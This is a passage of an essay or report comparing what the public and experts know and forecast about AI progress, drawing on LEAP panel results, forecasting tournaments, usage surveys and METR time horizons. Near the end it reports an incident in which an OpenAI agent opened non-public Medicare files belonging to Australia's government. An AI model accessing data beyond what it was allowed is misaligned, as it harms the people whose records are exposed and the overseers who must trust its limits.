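Verí sorts the existing instruments into four domains: knowledge and use, checking what AI says, relying on it sensibly, and controlling agents. The four do not include knowledge of how quickly AI is improving. By Verí's classification, 17 of 20 instruments contain nothing about controlling agents.

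Some polls ask people what AI can do without marking their answers right or wrong. In June 2026, YouGov (2026) asked American workers whether AI could do other people's jobs as well. 23% said definitely not, 33% probably not, 20% probably and 9% definitely. Verasight's *Many Americans in the labor force say AI could do some of their work tasks* reports answers from 971 people in the summer of 2025 about how much of their own job AI could do. Half said not much or none, 37% said some, and 13% said most or all.

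Nobody can grade these answers without knowing which jobs they describe. "None" is about right for a roofer but almost certainly wrong for a translator. For questions about whole jobs, "probably not" is a reasonable reading of OpenAI's results with its own agents, but a METR researcher and someone who thinks ChatGPT follows a script could both give that answer. Surveys could test knowledge better by describing one specific task, stating how long it takes a professional, and asking whether the best available system usually completes it.

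There is also little evidence on whether people know who builds these systems. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll · May 2026* (2026) listed six AI companies, most with their best-known products, and asked in an open question whether respondents felt strongly about any of them. Most had little to say because they did not know enough to tell the companies apart.

### From a wrong mechanism to a wrong forecast

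Suppose a dentist believes that ChatGPT looks up its answers in a database. When it writes her a good letter to an insurer, she concludes that the database contains good letters. She thinks the system can return only what somebody has stored, and that it improves when people add more. If asked whether AI will ever write scheduling software for the odd rules of her own practice, or prove a theorem that mathematicians have failed to prove, she will say no to both, because nobody has written that program or that proof for it to look up.

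She reasons correctly from a false premise. A language model composes its answer piece by piece and can write something that nobody has written before. Whether the program runs or the proof holds depends on the model's ability, which developers can improve and METR can measure.

The dentist will also struggle to notice her mistake, because she can explain every impressive answer as something already in the database. And she will trust the system too much on facts, assuming, for example, that a drug dose it gives her came from a reference work. Mishra worries mainly about this second error, which matters more to a patient, though the first matters more for judging where AI is heading.

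The teacher who calls AI a fancy autocomplete would have answered the Searchlight survey question correctly by choosing "guessing what words should come next," but she still thinks that AI cannot do an hour of professional work. She has mistaken a description of how the model produces text for a limit on how good the text can be. Mishra also does not report whether people who chose the database answer expect less progress than people who did not, so the link between people's beliefs about how AI works and the progress they expect is an inference.

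Gina King, an investor whom YouGov interviewed about its LLM question, found the result unremarkable because consumers have always cared whether technology works and used it without understanding it. She is right about using AI, just as most drivers drive perfectly well without being able to explain a fuel injector. But voters and officials who judge AI policy have to forecast what AI will be able to do, which drivers rarely have to do for cars. Experience with a chatbot also goes out of date much faster than experience with a car.

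Even to forecast AI progress, people need to know less about how AI works than the tests suggest. Many people who could not have explained a transistor knew that computers got much faster every few years, and they planned accordingly. Someone who knows how fast AI's time horizon has grown knows more about its direction than someone who can define a token, one of the chunks of text that a model processes. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that some questions in a well-known test on generative AI may measure unfamiliarity with jargon more than the ability to use AI.

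The most damaging gaps in knowledge are those that make people think a future is impossible or overlook how fast it could arrive. These include believing that AI only retrieves stored answers, not knowing that agents can carry out long tasks, and not knowing that the best systems were far weaker two years ago. Another is the assumption, which researchers have studied in experiments, that a model that fails at something easy must also fail at everything harder. Not knowing that developers are aiming at superintelligence also matters, whether or not they succeed, because it leaves people unaware of how much money and effort is going into further progress. It makes little difference whether someone can expand "LLM" or choose a temperature setting. A voter can also follow the trend without knowing that Anthropic makes Claude, but a legislator deciding which companies to regulate needs to know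 such details.

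## Forecasts by the public and by experts, compared with what happened

Forecasts directly test whether people know how fast language models will improve, which even someone who understands how the models work may not know. They can later be compared with what happened. Many of the best data come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. The institute, which studies how well people predict events, asks specialists and ordinary Americans the same questions.

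### How the panel works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes three groups. The first is 339 experts, made up of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The second is 60 superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy. Most of them finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run for US intelligence agencies. The third is 1,400 members of the US public.

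About once a month, the institute asks the panel five or six questions. For most questions, panelists give a median, the value they think the outcome is as likely to exceed as to fall below, along with a higher and a lower estimate. The institute rewards accuracy on questions that will have a clear answer, which gives panelists a reason to report what they believe.

The public group is unusually engaged. The institute mostly invited people who had already taken part in its demanding, multi-week projects through a website for paid research participants. It then recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education ended with high school. It weighted the answers to match the US population on age, gender, race, income, education and party, but this can't correct for participants being unusually curious. The median member of the public spent 29 minutes on each survey, two or three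 times as long as Pew aims for with its own panel.

LEAP and Pew both asked the public and experts how AI would affect the United States over the next 20 years. In LEAP's eighth wave, 42% of the public and 57.5% of experts expected a somewhat or very positive effect, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). When Pew surveyed both groups in 2024, the figures were 17% and 56%, according to Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?* The results for experts are almost the same, but those for the public differ by 25 points. The answer options may have differed, but Pew's figures from February 2026 show no sign that Americans had become more favorable to AI since 2024. LEAP's public sample is therefore probably much more favorable to AI than Americans in general, and its forecasts may be unrepresentative too.

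The institute also gives panelists background information and, where it can, the current value of whatever they are forecasting, so they don't have to know how good AI is today. Differences between the groups therefore mostly reflect where people think AI is going. The gap might be wider in a survey that didn't provide this information.

Carelessness does not seem to explain the differences. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not, and neither group systematically expected more progress.

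The experts were also volunteers. Of those who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of the leading laboratories made up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. Weighting the responses to correct for both differences changed the results little.

### Where the public expects less

In the first three waves, conducted in 2025, the public's median forecast implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons and more progress in 21%. In the other 9%, the difference was not statistically significant. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the results, and the paper by Murphy and colleagues give these examples:

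| Forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars by the end of 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, by 2030 | 75% | 50% |
| Sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 15% |
| Chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by 2040 | 63% | 43% |

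The public expected AI to advance. Self-driving cars provided about 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in late 2024, so even the public's forecast of 12% implies more than fortyfold growth in six years.

The two groups' forecasts also overlap a great deal. Murphy and colleagues report that a randomly chosen expert was 16% more likely than chance to predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public. If that figure is Cliff's delta, the statistic they name for such comparisons, the expert would give the faster forecast in about 58 of every 100 pairs. Experts also disagree widely among themselves. A quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers made similar forecasts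 as groups, so the experts' fields explained little of this disagreement.

The institute has twice asked panelists, nine months apart, how much AI will have affected society by 2040. They answer on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average expected level rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public.

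Changes in a forecast measure surprise, so someone who noticed the nine months of rapid progress in 2025 but had expected it would have had no reason to change her answer. Superforecasters changed their forecasts the most, partly because they had started lower than the experts. The public started lower still and hardly changed its forecasts, which suggests that many people either missed the news or did not think it mattered for society. The scale does not separate these two explanations.

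### From three hours to eight

The groups disagreed most clearly about METR's time horizon. In the eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. On May 8, before it closed, METR published a value of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The number of doublings from there to eight hours is

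log₂(8 / 3.1) ≈ 1.37

At a doubling time of four months, that takes about five and a half months, until late October 2026. At the older doubling time of seven months, it takes between nine and ten months, until late February 2027. Even the later date is about a year before the superforecasters' median, three years before the experts' and ten years before the public's.

The later dates look odd beside the panelists' short-term forecasts. The median forecast for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 was 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. So the public expected the horizon to double in the last eight months of 2026, and then to take another ten years or more to grow from three hours to eight, which is about one doubling every seven years. The experts' answers imply a doubling every two and a half to three years after 2026, and the superforecasters'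 imply one every 10 to 20 months.

Many panelists probably answered the two questions separately, starting from the current value for the first and from a general sense of how far off such things are for the second. Some may have had good reasons to expect a sharp slowdown. Some may also have taken the second question to be about programming jobs in general, which would justify a later date.

The extrapolation could fail because it starts from a single model, whose value is based on few very long tasks. Even if the trend holds, it may reveal little about ordinary work, which is often harder to check than most of METR's tasks. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes large recent gains on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check.

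METR updated its chart in November 2026, but it had changed its set of tasks by then, so the new values may not be comparable with the one from May.

### Dates for AGI

AGI, as the institute defines it, is much more demanding than eight-hour software tasks. The system must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier.

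The 2050 date leaves out the one-in-five chance that AGI does not arrive this century. With that chance included, the experts would give AGI even odds of arriving by roughly 2057, an estimate interpolated from their published percentiles.

The institute's summary gives no date for when the public expects AGI. But anyone who expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks in 2037 should, to be consistent, expect AGI later than that.

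### The FrontierMath forecast

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, built the FrontierMath benchmark from very hard math problems whose answers a computer can check. The benchmark now has 295 problems in Tiers 1–3, its base set, and 43 exceptionally difficult ones in Tier 4. In LEAP's first waves, 23% of experts and 6% of the public predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues counted a forecast as predicting saturation if its median was a score of at least 90% on Tiers 1–3.

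In September 2026, Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated, as the Chinese technology site QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. This does not formally settle the LEAP question, which concerns the other tiers, but a model that can solve almost all of the hardest problems can very probably solve nine-tenths of the easier ones.

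Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, cites a secondary leaderboard on which two models had scored about 87% by June on Tiers 1–3, the tiers LEAP asked about. If that is right, AI passed the public's median forecast for 2030 (50%) and the experts' (75%) more than four years early.

Some of the rise came from corrections to the test. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, and scores rose generally, apparently because the old answer key had penalized correct answers. LEAP's panelists made their forecasts in 2025 about the uncorrected version, on which answering every problem correctly might not have earned full marks. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which is a reason to treat its models' scores with caution.

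The 23% and 6% are also shares of people, not probabilities. An expert whose median was 85% falls outside the 23%, even though she may have thought saturation quite likely. The figure therefore makes the other 77% of experts look more wrong than they were. Still, most people in both groups underestimated progress, the public more so than the experts.

### What forecasters in 2022 got wrong

People chosen for their forecasting skill showed the same tendency in an older set of forecasts. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on particular risks for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, including four about AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

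| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, experts had given these four outcomes a 24.6% chance and superforecasters 9.7%. Unlikely things do happen, and all four outcomes depended on the same advances in language models, so they count as fewer than four separate failures. But in every case the forecasters underestimated progress.

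The forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost between $3.50 and $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, and their typical score would have placed them around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. This is the best evidence that ordinary people forecast less accurately than specialists, but the questions covered nuclear weapons and energy as well as AI, and the result doesn't show how the public did on the AI questions alone.

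Individual superforecasters and experts were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not occur. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the medians were no more accurate than extending the trend.

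### Forecasters who expected fast progress

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to predict where AI would be at the end of that year. Their predictions were much closer to what happened. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of the 421 participants, most of whom had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, two decades before the LEAP experts' median for a less demanding kind of AGI.

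| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
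| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Forecasters were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two others and too high on SWE-Bench Verified. Their revenue forecasts were far too low. According to Epoch's review, many seem to have assumed revenue would keep doubling or tripling each year, but it grew almost fivefold. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did.

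These forecasters chose to take part, and one year of good benchmark forecasts does not prove that they are right about 2030. Within the group, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy also had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk, so it did not show whose long-term view to trust.

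Even full-time specialists have had to revise their forecasts in both directions. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the estimated chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, partly because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress its writer had thought plausible. Redwood's later post on software tasks reports that several models in a row beat expectations. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) recounts how a METR researcher published forecasts for 2026 on January 14 and found within weeks that those for software engineering were much too conservative.

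### The correction to LEAP's scenario question

The institute had to correct how it reported one of LEAP's first results. It had described three scenarios for the end of 2030, ranging from a slow one in which AI is a capable assistant to a rapid one in which it writes prizewinning novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks, and outperforms every freelance software engineer. According to the paper's first release, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

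The experts had answered a different question: what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. In comments on *Introducing LEAP*, a reader objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A panelist would answer 25% for "rapid" if she were certain that a quarter of her colleagues would choose it, or if she saw a one-in-four chance that all of them would and otherwise expected none to. The institute accepted the point and changed the wording in the paper and the announcement. It now describes the 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert thinks will choose the rapid scenario.

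Critics also argued that the slow scenario describes a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Panelists who expected AI to stall had to choose "slow" because there was no milder option, so the results don't show how many experts expect almost no progress.

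By late 2026, it was already debatable whether the software part of the slow scenario had come true. The best model had a success rate above 50% on METR's eight-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents completed only about a third of the company's own four-to-eight-hour research tasks. Panelists in 2030 may disagree about what has happened as well as what will happen next.

Good Judgment, the company through which the institute recruited its superforecasters, has separately complained about a later wave. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), it objected that the institute's blog post made the superforecasters sound "bullish" about AI's forecasting ability and left out the nuance in the full report.

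None of this affects the 2028, 2030 and 2037 dates for eight-hour tasks, which come from a direct question about a measurable quantity.

### Expecting slower progress and worrying more

People who expect slower progress in AI do not necessarily expect less change from it. Pew's 2024 survey put many of the same questions to 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts drawn from authors and presenters at AI conferences. 56% of the public and 25% of the experts were highly concerned about AI causing job losses, according to an 80,000 Hours interview with Pew's Eileen Yam. The survey also found that 51% of the public were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, compared with 15% of experts.

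Other Pew answers come closer to forecasts than the answers about concern do. In an earlier survey of 11,004 adults, 62% expected AI to have a major impact on workers over the next 20 years, but only 28% expected a major impact on themselves. Yam also said that 36% of the public thought people were making AI out to be a smaller deal than it really is, while 21% thought people were making it out to be a bigger deal.

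A person can consistently expect slower AI progress but more disruption than someone else does. For example, a call-center worker on the LEAP panel might forecast that AI will not manage eight-hour software tasks until 2037, but also expect a chatbot to take her job next year because her calls last only four minutes. An economist on the same panel might expect AI to manage the eight-hour tasks by 2028, but think that new jobs will replace most of those that disappear.

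The public expects less harm of some kinds than experts do, however. In LEAP's ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that, before the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median was 35% for the public, 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). Part of the contrast with Pew may come from LEAP's more favorable sample. Still, a poll showing high public concern about AI can't substitute for the public's forecasts, even about disasters.

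Experts can misjudge the public as well. Nearly 80% of the experts in Pew's survey thought Americans interact with AI several times a day or more, while only 27% of adults said they did. Some of that gap is the public's error, because people use AI in maps and search engines without noticing. That does not explain the AI Digest forecasters' error. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, more than three times the actual share.

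## Who has used the strongest systems, and who learns of them first

Specialists and the public may expect such different things from AI partly because they have used different systems. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who was on OpenAI's founding team, argued this in an April 2026 post. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, he described two groups that talk past each other. One has tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode and judges AI by the silly mistakes those made. The other uses the latest models for professional work in programming, mathematics and research, inside tools such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. These tools let a model edit files, run programs and carry out long tasks on its own.

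### Karpathy's explanation

Karpathy's post makes two independent claims. One is that many people have tried only weak or outdated models. Willison (2026), a post on a programmer's blog, gives voice mode as an example. ChatGPT's voice mode said its knowledge ended in April 2024, which would make it a model from the time of GPT-4o, about two years old when the post was written. Chatbots can be wrong about themselves, but Karpathy also thought OpenAI had neglected voice mode. People could easily assume that an AI they can talk to is the most advanced one.

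The other claim is that AI has recently improved most at tasks that few people use it for. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check the result, as it can by running tests on a program. No such test exists for a letter of condolence. Karpathy, quoted by Willison, adds that technical work is worth more to business customers, so developers put more of their staff on it.

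If the second claim is right, giving everyone a subscription would not close the gap, because someone who asks the best model for recipes would see little of the improvement.

### How many people have used what

In surveys from early 2026, the share of people who reported using AI fell quickly as the questions came closer to asking about the strongest systems. YouGov (2026) asked Americans in February whether they had used AI, and YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) asked in April about particular tasks. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 adults in March for Epoch AI, and Gottfried and colleagues asked about chatbots in Pew's February survey.

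| What people said | Share of US adults | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Have used AI | 63% | YouGov |
| Used an AI service in the past week | about 50% | Ipsos |
| Use chatbots | 49% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Use AI regularly | 23% | YouGov |
| Have used AI to help with coding | 11% | YouGov |
| Used AI in the past week and have at some time used an AI agent | about 5% | Ipsos |
| Pay for ChatGPT themselves | 4% | Ipsos |

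The figure for agents comes from multiplying two results, since 9% of past-week users said they had used a system that completed tasks autonomously.

The broadest measures of AI use are the least reliable. SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) found that in May, 65% of adults had used an AI platform in the past week, 15 points more than Ipsos had found two months earlier. Use may have grown, but it is unlikely to have grown that much in two months, and people probably counted different things as using AI in the two surveys. Ipsos's figure includes some very light contact. Among people who said they had used Google's Gemini that week, 47% had seen an AI summary at the top of their search results, and only 39% had typed a question into Gemini itself.

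Most use is brief. In the Ipsos survey, 62% of past-week users did one or two quick tasks on the day they used AI most, and only 6% used it repeatedly or relied on it heavily. About 80% had at some time used AI to look things up, while 37% had used it for technical work, which included programming, math, and data analysis.

Younger and higher-income adults are more likely to use chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues found that 66% of adults under 30 used them, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over, and that 66% of upper-income adults did, compared with 41% of lower-income adults. Daily use is highest among people aged 30 to 49, at 34%, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026).

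Few non-users seem to be waiting for access. Six in ten said lack of interest was a major reason they didn't use chatbots, while fewer than a third said not knowing how was a major reason. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year. Their impression of AI therefore depends on the news, other people and any AI tools they tried in the past.

### Free, paid and strongest

Most people who use ChatGPT do so for free. In early 2026, OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers, or roughly one subscriber for every 18 users (eWeek, *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge*). The Bank of America Institute, which studies transactions by the bank's customers, found that about 3% of US households were paying for AI in February (New England Public Media, 2026). Neither figure includes everyone who has paid access through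 an employer or a university.

Paying for AI is a poor measure of who uses the strongest models. In August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, its chief executive Sam Altman gave figures for the use of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Daily use had risen from under 1% to 7% of free users, and from 7% to 24% of subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan (quoted in Willison 2025). Before GPT-5, subscribers could pick a stronger model from a menu, and Willison took the figures to show that few had done so. So in the summer of 2025, even most paying customers were judging AI by a weaker model than the best one their plan included.

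The number of subscribers may become even less informative. Muppidi's *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* reported that OpenAI expected tens of millions of its $20 subscribers to move in 2026 to a cheaper plan with advertisements.

Many people do not know which AI they are using. In the Ipsos survey, 25% of users were not sure whether a service had ever switched them to a less capable or slower version. Among the 165 respondents with a ChatGPT subscription, 30% could not say which plan they had. Another 25% said they had Pro, a more expensive plan than Plus, but some may have thought "Pro" meant any paid plan. Surveys that ask people to name their model would probably get many wrong answers.

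Still, free users sometimes get new models. Altman's figures show that a developer can change what tens of millions of people use by changing the default. Regular users therefore see some of AI's progress without any effort, though late and in weakened form, while someone who gave up on ChatGPT in 2023 sees none of it this way.

### Coding agents

Use of coding agents is the closest available measure of Karpathy's second group. OpenAI's *Next phase of enterprise AI* reported that Codex had 3 million weekly users, about one for every 300 weekly users of ChatGPT. The ratio understates the use of agents overall, because many programmers use Claude Code or other tools instead. But the group remains small. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* cites Pew figures showing that only 6% of US adults had used Claude in any form.

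People who use coding agents give them much longer tasks than most chatbot users have tried. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* estimates that by May 2026, 70.2% of individual Codex users had asked for work that would take a person more than an hour. The estimate covers what users asked for, and many of those requests may have failed. But even someone who watches an agent fail at a three-hour job learns something about what AI can do that they wouldn't learn by asking a chatbot for a recipe.

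The public is unlikely to catch up by using AI to code. In YouGov's April survey, 52% said they had not used AI for coding and would not consider it, presumably because most of them don't need a program written.

Use by occupation is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) found that 38% of employed AI users on free plans used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for it themselves and 76% of those whose employers paid. It is unclear whether better tools lead people to use AI at work or whether people whose work suits AI get better tools. Epoch AI's *Employer provided AI by occupation* divided workers in a later survey, from July, by occupation. But only 469 respondents had used AI for work in the previous week, and the groups had as few as 49 people. Samples this small could reveal a large difference between programmers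 and cleaners, but not a modest one between lawyers and accountants.

### Differences between countries and inside companies

American surveys cover only a small part of ChatGPT's audience, since almost 90% of its users live outside the United States and Canada, according to The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that weekly users have grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia and in less developed countries.

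How people use AI still differs widely between countries. In January, OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compared the 70-plus countries with the most ChatGPT users. People in Singapore, the leading country for coding, sent more than three times as many coding messages as people in a typical country. For looking up information and making creative media, the leading countries were only 46% ahead. So countries differ most in coding, the kind of work where Karpathy says AI has improved most.

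OpenAI also compared countries by how much reasoning its models did for Plus subscribers, measured in the tokens the models generated while working on a problem. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages, ahead of many richer countries. OpenAI acknowledges that only keen users may subscribe in poorer countries, where $20 a month is a larger share of income. The averages therefore don't show that people in Pakistan have seen more of AI's abilities than people in the Netherlands. Use also varies within countries. Ten cities have about half of India's AI users but less than a tenth of its population, according to *OpenAI ranks India among top AI markets globally, highlights adoption gap*.

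The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as much reasoning as the median Plus subscriber, while a "power user," at the 95th percentile of subscribers, used seven times as much as the median. The employee comparison is not quite fair, because a few extremely heavy users can raise an average far more than a median. It also leaves out employees' use of Codex, which would raise the figure.

The use of plugins, which are add-ons that extend what OpenAI's tools can do, follows the same pattern. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports that 95% of OpenAI employees used them each week, compared with 21% of active users at the customers that use AI most and 9% at typical customers. In January 2026, the tenth of companies that use AI most generated 2.6 times as much AI output per user as typical companies, and by June they generated 8.3 times as much.

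heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that OpenAI treats heavy use of reasoning as a sign of productivity, and that OpenAI itself would gain most from heavier use. A subscriber who asks short questions and gets what he needs has not failed at anything. As measures of exposure to what the models can do, however, the figures are useful, and that is all that Karpathy's explanation needs.

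### How well the explanation holds up

The data strongly support Karpathy's claim about who uses which AI systems. Few people pay for AI, fewer use agents, and most have never asked an AI to do the kind of work that specialists base their views of AI on.

His claim that progress has been concentrated in technical work is less certain. METR's time horizons for operating a computer by sight were growing about as fast as those for software. This suggests that someone who tested an AI agent once a year on booking a trip would also notice large improvements. It does not contradict him outright, since a computer can check most computer-use tasks too.

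None of these surveys shows that using AI systems explains what people believe. To test that, a pollster would have to ask the same people which systems they have used and how long a task they think the best ones can complete, then compare programmers who use agents with those who don't. In the Searchlight survey, regular users of AI understood how chatbots work only slightly better than everyone else, so it isn't safe to assume they know more about what AI can do, though they might.

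### How quickly an impression goes out of date

Even an accurate impression of AI does not stay accurate for long. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every *d* months, a view formed *t* months ago is out of date by a factor of

2^(t/d)

The table applies this to three doubling times: METR's original estimate of seven months, a middle value of four months, and the 89 days in METR's January 2026 figures.

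| Age of the impression | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times | 17 times |
| 2 years | 11 times | 64 times | about 290 times |

The middle column can be checked against actual models. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the 50% horizon grew 61-fold in 29 months, doubling about every five months. Someone who judged GPT-4 correctly at its release and then paid no attention until GPT-5 came out would by then have underestimated the horizon 61-fold.

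People's idea of the pace can also go out of date. OpenAI's January 2026 report on the capability overhang still gave a doubling time of roughly seven months, citing METR's March 2025 paper. METR published a much shorter doubling time for recent models in January 2026 as well.

An eightfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete does not make it eight times as useful, as METR's curve for the chance of success shows. Claude Mythos Preview's horizons, taken as 16 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%, imply a slope β of about 0.84 for this curve. With that slope, when a model's 50% horizon grows from one hour to eight, its success rate rises only from 89% to 98% on five-minute tasks and from 15% to 50% on eight-hour tasks.

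An estate agent who uses AI to write property descriptions that would take her five minutes would notice somewhat fewer bad ones. A programmer facing a day-long repair would find that a tool she had rightly ignored now worked half the time. Both are right about their own experience, and the estate agent's impression from last year may still be good enough for her own work. It misleads her only if she uses it to judge what AI can do for other people or what it will be able to do next.

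Longer horizons can also make failures slower to detect, which the formula doesn't account for. Someone may need an hour to discover that an agent failed at an eight-hour task, but only seconds to spot a bad property description.

### The order in which people find out

Laboratory staff see new systems first. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the large laboratories work with models weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on later models months in advance. It contrasts an Anthropic data scientist, who watches AI improve all day and discusses it with colleagues at night, with a manager who has little time to experiment and uses AI for searches and emails. The portrait is a composite, but OpenAI's usage figures suggest that such differences are real.

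Outside testers, including METR and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, usually get access next. METR's May 2026 value for Claude Mythos Preview was for an early version of the model. Testers do not always share what they learn, because the developer may control what they can publish. Anthropic, for example, redacted METR's report.

Paying customers often get access to the strongest systems next, and then everyone else does. The age of ChatGPT's voice model suggests that some free users may wait much longer than others, depending on which part of a product they use.

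Seeing a model a few weeks early gives insiders a fairly small advantage. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a two-month lead means seeing a model that can handle tasks about 1.4 times as long. Someone relying on a two-year-old impression underestimates that length by a factor of 64. If leads of this size are typical, most of the awareness gap between a lab employee and a member of the public comes from models that the public could already have tried or read about.

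The lead grows when a developer keeps a model to itself or gives it only to chosen partners. Anthropic, for example, had not released the models behind the acceleration that METR found at the company. Nobody could have recognized the new trend in its first weeks, but Anthropic's staff could watch it develop for months before outsiders had any good evidence of it.

Holding back a model also makes it harder to believe the people who have used it, because outsiders can't test the model to check employees' public warnings. Axios notes that critics see hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing" when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development. Free users who see their chatbots make silly mistakes have some reason to agree with the critics.

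News of incidents can take longer to reach outsiders than news of models. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it twelve weeks later, on September 10, The Straits Times reported in October. It is unclear from those dates how much of the delay came before OpenAI noticed and how much came after, which matters for laws on disclosing incidents. Either way, for twelve weeks Australian officials did not know something important about what AI agents could do and had already done, and they could not have learned it by using ChatGPT.

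### Why heavy users may be wrong

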